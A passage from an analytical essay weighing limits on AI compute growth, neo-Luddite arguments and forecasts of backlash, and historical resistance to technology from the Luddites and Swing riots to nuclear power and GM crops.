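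None of these scores measures intelligence in general. The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. In September, for example, Astra scored 170 on the index's mathematics tests but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The tests also favour mathematics and reasoning and are often unrealistic, and companies can tune their models to do well on them. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that then led the index, on real tasks from its own work. Its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of employees.

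The scores are even less informative about a singularity. Progress on the ECI has been linear since late 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year would double the horizon about every four months. Linear progress on the ECI would therefore be exponential on METR's scale, but neither shows the ever-rising growth rate of an intelligence explosion. The index mostly covers released models, though, so the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic may not show up in it yet.

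### Spending cannot outgrow the economy

The better skeptical argument is that money, which has replaced transistors as the main source of growth in training compute, is limited too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware later put the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone at about $725 billion. Axios noted that computation was getting cheaper, but people were using so much more of it that total spending kept rising, and even these sums were not enough to meet demand.

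Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output, or 3% of America's. Suppose it reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and companies then want to quadruple the world's AI computing power every year, about as fast as OpenAI's has grown. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. It would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly two-thirds of what the American economy now produces, and exceed the world's present output in 2032.

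The leading AI companies have avoided this limit so far by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. If two companies that together hold 20% quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold more than 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total.

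Growth in the world's supply of AI computing power has already slowed. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may be only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2.5-fold rate is roughly what one would expect if the largest cloud companies' investment grows 70% a year and computing power per dollar grows 49% a year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5).

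Paying for that growth is becoming harder. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Unless their income caught up, the companies would then have to fund further growth with savings, borrowing or money from new shareholders.

### Electricity and memory

Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become scarce before money or chips. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year in their data, even though performance per watt improved by 34% a year. The largest machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the largest in 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, which is about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and far more than any industrial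 site uses.

Electricity supply had not stopped the trend by late 2026. The extrapolation gave 600 megawatts for the largest machine in June 2026, while the largest real data centres were approaching a gigawatt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That pace may slow. Colossus 2, the largest site known in November 2026, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that size sooner, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

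A gigawatt data center takes around two years to build, and permits, grid equipment and local opposition can cause delays. If one site doesn't have enough power, companies can divide a training run among several, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. But this does not reduce the total electricity they need, and AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State.

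Memory is harder to work around. DRAM density is growing so slowly that manufacturers can supply much more memory only by processing more wafers, which eventually means building more factories. One independent analyst estimated that AI used 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production capacity and was expanding into the rest as fast as the supply of memory and packaging allowed. Once AI has taken up the remaining capacity, the supply of chips can grow only as fast as the industry builds factories.

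There are signs of a shortage. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% in 2026, making the same computation more expensive for companies that rented, even though newer chips offered more performance per dollar. But memory has not yet held back the running of AI agents. The world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year by a new measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

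### Forecasts of a slowdown

Several forecasters expect these limits to slow the growth of compute by about 2030. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading companies will no longer be able to increase their share of the world's chips, and it discusses a possible slowdown in 2029.

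Another forecaster, writing online, calculated that if leading training systems reached a cost of about $140 billion in 2028 and spending then levelled off, training compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of the previous six years would take more than 22 years. A critic of this forecast started from chip production instead of budgets and got a similar figure of about 1.55-fold a year, based on 30% more chips and 20% better ones each year. Both calculations assume that AI does not transform the economy first, and the forecaster presented this as a possibility rather than the most likely outcome.

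Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if they continued to lengthen by 40% a year, the largest would last 16 months in 2030, which is longer than makes sense. A company that starts such a run commits itself to the chips and algorithms available at the time, and a competitor that waits a few months can overtake it with better ones.

A slowdown is much more certain than its date, which depends on how much investors are willing to risk. Pilz and colleagues expected there to be enough chips and money until 2030, while Ord expected growth to slow years earlier. Both forecasts could be wrong about the next few years, but exponential growth in spending has to end unless the economy starts growing at a similar rate.

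### Revenue and better algorithms

So far investors have been willing to pay for more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced the plan in November 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. Lenders committed much of the money before revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute.

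This is good evidence for the next year or two but weaker evidence for 2030. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt but wanted 8.5% on the part without Broadcom's guarantee, which would also be repaid last. They evidently saw a real risk that Anthropic would be unable to pay. Anthropic's revenue also grew fivefold in about five months, a rate no company can keep up for long.

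The size of the economy also limits how much AI companies can spend from revenue. Customers can shift money to AI from other uses for a while, but fourfold annual growth in compute would soon require AI to make the whole economy grow much faster. An advocate of the singularity may expect that to happen, but then the growth in compute is no longer independent evidence for the forecast, because it can continue only if the forecast is already coming true.

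A freeze in spending would not stop progress suddenly, because companies would still buy better chips every year. Suppose annual purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then froze while performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year. If nobody retired any old chips, total installed computing power would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

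Algorithms could also keep improving. If spending and the length of runs froze but the other two rows of the table continued as before, the ECI would gain almost 9 points a year instead of 14, which is still faster than the 6 points a year of the older models. This estimate depends heavily on the figure for algorithms, which Ho and colleagues put at 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about 2 to 12 points. The 9-point estimate is also probably too high, because researchers test new algorithms on the same chips. With less growth in compute, they could test fewer ideas, especially at the scale of the largest models.

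## The neo-Luddite case and forecasts of revolt

If growth in computing stalls, the singularity may never come, but most neo-Luddite complaints would still apply. Neo-Luddites say that machines damage work, communities, nature and human freedom, and they already made these complaints about the technology of the 1990s. Only their fear that machines could wipe out humanity depends on something like the singularity.

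### The main texts

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist from New Mexico, set out the movement's principles in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), reprinted by The Anarchist Library. She writes that neo-Luddites oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, not all technology, and that they consider every technology political because its makers design it to serve particular interests. She also warns against judging a machine only by its usefulness to oneself. Someone who can't imagine life without a word processor, she argues, should also consider the workers exposed to toxic chemicals in electronics factories and the power that databases give to large companies.

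Her programme goes further than her principles. She wants to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, as well as television. In their place she favours small-scale technologies that their users design and understand, such as community solar and wind power. Solar power is hard to reconcile with the rest of her programme, because solar panels are semiconductor devices and making them requires chemical plants.

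According to *The Neo-Luddites*, Kirkpatrick Sale's survey of the movement, the manifesto grew out of Glendinning's book about people made ill by asbestos, pesticides, radiation or drugs. These injuries were real, but studying only victims cannot show whether a technology does more harm than good. Glendinning (2012) later described the feeling behind the manifesto, recalling that people felt more rooted and more ready to help a friend before digital communication took over.

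Sale, who wrote a history of the original Luddites, made two moral judgments against computers in a 1995 interview, excerpts of which are in Elon University's archive of predictions. He said that computers help large organisations make money and goods more efficiently, and so destroy nature faster. His interviewer, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, objected that technology need not be centralised. Sale replied that the industrial system produces uniformity by design and that a few exceptions do not change it.

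Sale's survey borrows an example from the activist Jerry Mander, who argued that a nuclear power plant could not be "good" even if saints ran it, because it would still be dangerous, expensive and centralising. The argument fits personal computers badly, since both small groups and corporations use them. It fits the leading AI models better, because only a few companies can afford to train them, though people can run smaller models on their own machines.

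The French thinker Jacques Ellul supplied much of the neo-Luddite theory. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he uses "technique" for all the methods people adopt for efficiency, including machinery, management and propaganda. Ellul argues that people have no real choice between a more efficient method and a less efficient one, because anyone who keeps the old method has to compete with those who adopt the new one. Technique therefore spreads whether or not people like its effects, and he expects it to grow geometrically and irreversibly.

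This is close to Kurzweil's feedback premise, and Vinge gave much the same reason for thinking no country could stop the singularity. But if Ellul is right, resistance is nearly hopeless. He denied being a fatalist and thought things could change if enough people recognised the threat to their freedom. That does not explain how those people would avoid losing to competitors who did not recognise it.

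Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign, took much from Ellul. In his 1995 manifesto, he argues that the parts of technological society depend on one another, so people cannot keep its medicine without also accepting its control over them. In a passage on intelligent machines, he suggests that the machines would not need to seize power, because people would hand them more and more decisions until society became so complex that switching them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil quoted this passage in a 1999 book, where Bill Joy read it and found some merit in the reasoning. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* reports that Sale said he and the bomber "share a great many views" but called the manifesto "ill-argued".

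Most neo-Luddites reject violence against people, and Sale helped write a statement saying so for a 1996 congress in Ohio. Books & Culture noted how hard it had been to free the name from its association with violence. Neo-Luddites are more divided about damage to property. Sale's survey includes environmentalists who disabled logging machinery and sank whaling ships, and Sale himself was known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer.

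Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. He argued that building nuclear weapons takes rare materials and a large state programme, while genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might take only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. He thought a small group, or an accident, could then do almost unlimited damage.

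Joy proposed "relinquishment", which included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". According to a press report on the website of IATP, an American farm-policy institute, he cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent and wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, recalls that critics called Joy a Luddite and linked him to Kaczynski. The label fits only loosely, since Joy did not object to most existing technology.

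Several recent writers have reclaimed the name Luddite on behalf of workers. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant argues that the original Luddites objected to factory owners who used machines to cut pay, not to machinery itself, and he compares those owners with today's technology companies. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) makes a Marxist case for slowing down technology that managers use to control their staff. In *Against the Machine* (2025), the English novelist Paul Kingsnorth makes a broader criticism, treating modern technology and the economy behind it as a single system that cuts people off from place, nature and religion.

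These books and essays contain four separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Main proponents | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines degrade work and enrich their owners | Merchant, Mueller | Better pay and more control for workers in automated trades |
| Machines damage communities and nature | Glendinning, Sale, Kingsnorth | Falling pollution and stronger communities as technology spreads |
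| People lose the freedom to refuse technology | Ellul, Kaczynski | Societies that reject a useful technology without falling behind |
| Advanced machines could end the human species | Joy | Evidence that such machines are impossible or controllable |

The remedies differ as well. Merchant would have less to object to if employees owned an AI company and shared its profits, but that would not make the company's models safer. A ban on superhuman AI might satisfy Joy, but it would not help a warehouse worker whose pace is set by ordinary software.

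### Would relinquishment need a police state?

Kurzweil replies to Joy that only a totalitarian state could make people give up whole fields of research, because those fields advance through thousands of small, useful steps. He thinks even such a state would fail, since less responsible people would continue the work underground. He prefers "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up particular dangerous designs and keep the rest. They could agree, for example, never to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

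The philosopher Max More makes a harsher case in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argues that six billion people will never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that governments have failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If responsible countries alone gave up the research, he argues, they would be disarming themselves. In 2010, the legal scholar John McGinnis similarly argued that nobody could verify a ban on AI, because it is easy to hide and has peaceful as well as military uses.

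Neo-Luddites reply that technology already produces the control that Kurzweil fears. Glendinning says that computers concentrate political power, and Sale says that they increase surveillance. A ban does not always require a police state, since many democracies prohibit human cloning. Joy addressed the danger of disarming alone by noting that the United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, since creating them would have taken enormous effort but other countries or terrorists could then have copied them easily.

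The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. AI is easier to police for now because a data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide, so inspectors would not have to search individual computers.

That advantage may not last. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues roughly estimate, a system that needs a giant data centre today would need about a two-hundredth of the computation in three years. A ban would have to become more intrusive every year unless it also covered research on algorithms, the kind of knowledge Joy wanted people to stop pursuing. Kurzweil's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a permanent ban than to a pause of a few years.

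His own alternative has problems too. Ellul and Kaczynski would say that nobody can separate the good parts of the system from the bad. This may be wrong for nanotechnology. Extropy Institute mentions a proposal by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler for machines that stop working without an ingredient rarely found in nature. But a safe version of a general AI model is harder to find, because a program that finds security flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker. More concedes that careless or malicious developers would refuse even fine-grained limits.

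John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for ignoring the social forces that shape how technology develops. Those forces might also prevent the singularity, so this criticism offers its advocates little comfort.

### The cost of doing without

More's other objection is the moral one that a ban could kill people too, because billions suffer from illnesses that new technology might cure. He calls ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". Kurzweil similarly asks whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on their treatments must stop because somebody might misuse it.

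Glendinning and the anarchist writer John Zerzan reply that industrial society causes many of the cancers it promises to cure. Theodore Roszak, a historian and neo-Luddite, raises a similar possibility in *In Defense of the Living Earth* but concedes much more. According to a course outline from the College of Charleston, Roszak owed his life to high-tech medicine and was grateful for it. He thought neo-Luddites could make many compromises with modern life and should concentrate on choosing the right ones.

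Roszak's position is easier to defend than Zerzan's. Asbestos and some other industrial products cause cancer, but people in rich countries now live about twice as long on average as people anywhere did in 1800.

A stronger reply is to compare the deaths that a delay would allow with the risk of extinction it would avoid. About 60 million people die each year. If a new technology would prevent all these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, delaying it by ten years would allow 600 million deaths, equal to about 7% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than seven percentage points. The threshold is lower if the technology would save fewer people, or if future generations count as well.

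More would reject the calculation because he thinks relinquishment would not lower the risk, so the dispute is again about whether a ban could work. Measurement cannot settle his other objection, that survival alone would not justify giving up the free pursuit of knowledge even if a ban improved humanity's chances.

### The bet between Sale and Kelly

During the 1995 interview, Kelly pressed Sale to say when technology would bring down civilisation, and Sale chose 2020. In CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), Sale admits that he hadn't thought about the date before then and liked it partly because it sounded like an optician's term. Kelly bet him $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of three disasters.

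They agreed to let William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both men, judge the bet. Patrick gave his ruling on the last day of 2020, and Kelly (2021) published it in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*.

| Disaster | Patrick's reasons | Winner of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Global currency collapse | The main currencies were stable and share prices were high | Kelly |
| Significant warfare between rich and poor | There was terrorism and unrest, but Asia's middle class was growing | Toss-up, with an edge to Sale |
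| Environmental disasters of significant size | Fires, floods, melting ice and record heat | Sale |

Patrick ruled for Kelly because the bet's wording required all three disasters to occur together, but he called it "a squeaker". Sale at first refused to accept the verdict or pay, but about a year later he agreed to pay $2,000, twice the original stake. He had conceded in 2019 that the collapse had not come yet, but his book *The Collapse of 2020* argued that all three collapses had already begun, according to BookTrib's *The Collapse of 2020 by Kirkpatrick Sale* (2020).

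The wording of the bet mattered a great deal. Sale needed all three disasters to happen, and if each had a 70% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be only 34%. Had the men made three separate bets, Sale might have won two. But the words "not even close" helped him, and Kelly later regretted using them.

One bet can still provide some evidence. If collapse by 2020 was 80% likely under Sale's theory and 10% likely under Kelly's, the result favours Kelly's theory by 4.5 to one. It counts much less against a neo-Luddite who expects a collapse but sets no date, though only because that forecast is harder to test. The result provides little evidence about whether technology does more harm than good, since Patrick thought the environmental forecast had largely come true. It provides none about superhuman machines, which were not part of the bet.

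### Forecasts that society will stop it

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, expects opponents of the singularity to go to war. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicts that people will split this century over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans. The "Cosmists" will want to build them, and the "Terrans" would rather kill the Cosmists than risk human extinction. De Garis leans towards the Cosmists.

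He expects the conflict to grow as people watch machines become cleverer. The Terrans would then strike first, because once artilects existed it would be too late. This reasoning is coherent, but it assumes that the Terrans have an army and cannot get what they want through legislation. His estimate of billions of deaths is even weaker, because it extends the rising death tolls of past major wars, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

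Martin Ford, an American software entrepreneur, argues that mass unemployment could slow progress toward the singularity even without a revolt. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), he reasons that machines capable of most routine jobs are easier to build than superhuman ones, so mass unemployment should come first. People without wages would stop spending, companies would lose customers, and investors would stop funding better machines.

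Suppose that workers receive 60% of national income and spend 95% of it, while owners receive the other 40% and spend half. Consumer spending is then 77% of national income. If automation halves the workers' share, consumer spending falls to 63.5%. But total demand need not fall, because owners might invest the difference, perhaps in more data centres. Governments could also tax the owners and support the unemployed, as Ford recommends. Falling consumer spending acts as the brake Ford describes only if neither happens on a large enough scale. There is little sign of this brake so far, since most executives surveyed in 2026 saw no effect of AI on employment and AI investment is still growing.

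Kurzweil also expects a Luddite reaction, but he thinks it will be too weak to matter. He has compared ethical objections to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. He argues that most people will want the benefits, especially in medicine, and that researchers who face a ban in one country can move to another. He also thinks each step will seem modest, so opponents will have no obvious moment to refuse. Ellul described the advance of technique in much the same way, but with regret.

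| Forecast | Events that would support it | Events that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis: war | Opponents organise and turn to violence as machines improve | Opposition stays peaceful or fades as machines improve |
| Ford: collapse of demand | Unemployment rises, consumer spending falls, then AI investment falls | AI investment keeps growing despite mass unemployment |
| Kurzweil: weak reaction | Projects move to other places and total AI computing grows as before | Bans or protests reduce the world total |

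Sale's survey gives Kurzweil some support, because it found that American workers had put up little resistance to computers and automation. The dockworkers' union, for example, accepted container shipping and a 90% cut in the workforce in return for guaranteed wages. Sale also cites a 1960 study by Clark Kerr and colleagues, which found that workers resist industrialisation mainly at its beginning, where traditions and communities are still strong, and later bargain for a share of the proceeds. If that pattern holds, unemployment alone will not start a revolt, particularly if governments or companies compensate the people who lose their jobs.

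Opponents of nuclear power did better. When Sale wrote in the 1990s, nobody had commissioned a new American nuclear plant since 1978. He credits campaigners who linked reactors to nuclear weapons and could point to the destruction of two Japanese cities. Rising construction costs also deterred buyers. If Sale is right about the campaigners, a deadly accident involving AI would be more likely to provoke a revolt than the gradual loss of jobs would.

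## Historical cases of resistance to technology

People who resist a technology rarely stop it everywhere. More often they delay it, drive it elsewhere or change the terms of its use. The Luddites of the 1810s had little lasting success at any of these. English farm labourers did better in 1830, and so did later opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, who won over some governments.

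### The Luddites, 1811–1817

The Luddites came from three textile regions and had different complaints, but they rose at about the same time because all three regions were in a slump. Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, explains that Britain's trade war with Napoleon had cut its textile makers off from their American customers, while bad harvests in 1810 and 1811 had raised food prices. The rioters signed their threats as Ned Ludd, a Nottinghamshire apprentice who had supposedly flattened his stocking frame with a hammer.

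| Region | Workers | Main target | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and its neighbours | Framework knitters, who made stockings and lace | "Wide" frames, and frames working for low rates | The old piece rates, and no more cheap stockings cut from flat cloth |
| Yorkshire | Croppers, who finished woollen cloth with hand shears | Shearing frames | Removal of the machines |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers | Steam-powered looms | Removal of the looms, alongside protests over food prices and politics |

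The Nottinghamshire knitters objected to a particular use of machinery, not to machinery itself. They already worked on complicated frames, which most of them rented, and nobody had complained about wide frames while knitters used them for other goods. They began to object when hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, used wide frames to make cheap stockings that needed less skill. The knitters broke frames to put pressure on the hosiers. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, calls this "collective bargaining by riot" and gives examples of eighteenth-century miners and weavers who won concessions by it.

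Frame-breaking worked briefly in Nottingham. After knitters broke fifty frames on one day in March 1811, a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old rates, and another meeting improved the offer in November. But the hosiers who agreed could not make the others comply, and the attacks resumed.

The Yorkshire croppers wanted to get rid of shearing frames because the machines would make their skill worthless. By early April 1812 they had driven them out of most of the small workshops that had adopted them, but the large mills kept theirs. When Luddites attacked the mill at Rawfolds, its owner, William Cartwright, and a party of soldiers fired on them, fatally wounding two. Two weeks later Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire, rioters burned down a mill that held about 170 steam looms, and another firm announced that it would stop using steam looms.

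The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808, according to Hobsbawm. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. Randall reports that this made prosecutions harder at first, because informers in Nottingham refused to give evidence that could hang someone. But the threat of the gallows and the extra troops soon quietened the region. The knitters then asked Parliament to regulate their trade, and the House of Lords rejected the bill. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

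In their last big raid, in June 1816, Luddites destroyed about 55 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat rebuilt his business in Devon, so Loughborough lost the jobs without stopping the technology. The movement was over after more hangings in 1817.

The machines spread quickly despite the resistance. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. In Yorkshire, the number of machine-driven shears rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, according to figures that the historian E. P. Thompson cites. By then 1,170 of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work, though a postwar slump was partly to blame.

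### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

The benefits of industrialization were slow to reach the original Luddites, though people who call someone a Luddite today usually mean that he is fighting progress that will benefit him. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, finds that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. The pattern reversed between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90% and real wages rose by 123%.

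Allen argues that the pause in wage growth was part of how the economy grew. New machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%. Factory owners invested much of this in more machines, and wages caught up once the country had enough capital. If he is right, a settlement that kept wages high in 1812 might have slowed the investment that later raised them.

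Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the gap because he calculates lower growth in output per worker. He also notes that historians have produced very different wage series. The 12% figure comes from Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark found much larger gains, as did Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
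| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 47% |

Neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's series convincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's. On Crafts's preferred figures, output per worker grew about twice as fast as wages over these 60 years, not four times as fast.

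Crafts also denies that workers received a shrinking share of national income. That share equals

labour's share = (money wage / price of output) / output per worker

The price in this formula is the average price of everything the country produces. Allen instead used the cost of living, which correctly measures what workers could buy but not their share of income. British factories exported much of their cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper much faster than the food workers bought. With the correct prices, labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. Part of the gain from the new machines evidently went to foreigners, who paid less and less for British cloth.

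These averages don't show what happened to the people who broke the machines. A cropper who was 25 in 1812 was 53 by 1840, when British wages in general began to catch up, and his trade had almost disappeared. He was right to think that the shearing frame would hurt him, even if it would not hurt his grandchildren. A fair comparison would also account for how workers would have lived without the new machines. Crafts estimates that under pre-industrial conditions, population growth as fast as Britain's would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820, so even a small rise was better than it looks.

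### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Over the next two years, rioters who called themselves followers of "Captain Swing" caused about 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest across 45 counties. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive.

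Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched nearly 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning one, usually because a farm that had one was for sale or to let. After adding machines listed in official farm surveys, they compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

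The comparison could understate the machines' effect, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them, or overstate it, because something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth addressed both problems by using differences in soil. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil type had made no difference to unrest. This is strong evidence that the machines caused many of the riots.

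The size of the effect is less certain. The study's soil-based estimate is between 6.4 and 6.6 riots for each additional machine, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. But the study records only about 600 machines, and 6.4 riots for each would make 3,800 riots, more than took place. The estimate has a wide margin of error and probably applies best to wheat-growing parishes. The records also miss most of the machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had appeared in the advertisements. If the records include one machine in nine, each real machine caused roughly 0.7 riots.

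Machines led to about a third as many riots in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, as elsewhere. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land and labourers could no longer keep a cow on it. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive.

The government eventually sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19. Even so, the rioters seem to have delayed the machines. Hobsbawm says this was apparently the most effective machine-breaking of all, because threshing machines did not return on anything like their old scale. The working paper *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017, revised 2019) estimates from advertisements that between 1832 and 1853 a parish at an average distance from a riot adopted 42% more threshing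 and mowing machines than a parish where a riot had occurred. The more distant parish also had a third more inventors with patents.

These results are weaker than those on the causes of the riots, and the main text of the published article leaves them out. The soil comparison does not support them, so parishes that rioted may have differed in other ways. Farmers in riot districts also had good reason not to advertise that they owned machines.

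Opposition does not fully explain the delay in adopting threshing machines. Some farmers put their machines outside for the rioters to break, and some magistrates advised farmers to give them up. The Poor Law made each parish support its own unemployed, largely at the expense of local farmers and landowners. A farmer who replaced workers with a machine might therefore still have to support them through his taxes. When a machine saves its owner so little, a modest threat can be enough to make him give it up. Steam-powered threshing became common later in the century.

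### Why governments took sides

British governments had not always protected machines. Hobsbawm dates the change to the seventeenth century, after which ministers increasingly favoured profitable enterprise over old livelihoods. The change was slow, and when weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, Parliament still approved an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. By 1812 the knitters faced a government that believed in free markets and, since the French Revolution, had seen rioters as possible revolutionaries.

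In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that earlier rulers often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared that unemployed workers would revolt. In his account, British ministers came to worry more about foreign competitors than about revolt, while merchants and manufacturers gained influence and the displaced workers had no vote. The economic historian Joel Mokyr also stresses competition between countries in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Because Europe had many rival states, an inventor turned away by one ruler could take his idea to another.

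These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that the Luddites' defeat is a poor guide to what happens in a democracy. Today, a government that ignores displaced workers risks losing an election. But governments can still fear falling behind a rival as much as Britain's did in 1812.

### Nuclear power

American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s. Sale gives campaigners much of the credit, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors a year before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned many more people against nuclear power. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates were high. Construction costs were also rising, partly because opponents demanded stricter rules and challenged licences, so nobody can fully separate the effect of opposition from that of cost.

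Opposition has stopped nuclear plants even after they were built. These cases are a cleaner test of its effect, because the owners had already paid for construction. Austria completed a plant at Zwentendorf, but 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it never opened. On Long Island, the Shoreham plant cost about $6 billion but never sold electricity commercially, largely because the local county refused to approve any evacuation plan. Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, after Chernobyl and a referendum, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023.

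Opposition slowed nuclear power only in some countries. France also had large protests, but its state-owned utility built dozens of reactors, and the country now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. China had no commercial reactors in 1990 and now has about 60. The world's nuclear output reached a record in 2024, but it was barely higher than in 2006, and its share of electricity had fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. If opposition had only shifted reactor construction from one country to another, as Kurzweil would predict, world output should have grown faster, though high costs could also explain the stagnation.

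### Modified crops in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified crops kept them out of most of the continent's fields. EU governments stopped approving new ones in 1998 and resumed in 2004. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. At its peak in 2013 it covered about 150,000 hectares, more than 90% of them in Spain. Farmers worldwide plant around 200 million hectares of modified crops.

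Weak demand from farmers explains some of this, since the maize is useful only where a particular moth damages the harvest. But Spanish farmers were free to plant it, and it made up roughly a third of their maize, so farmers elsewhere in southern Europe would probably have planted some too. Campaigners helped to create the weak demand from shoppers, so that is harder to separate from opposition.

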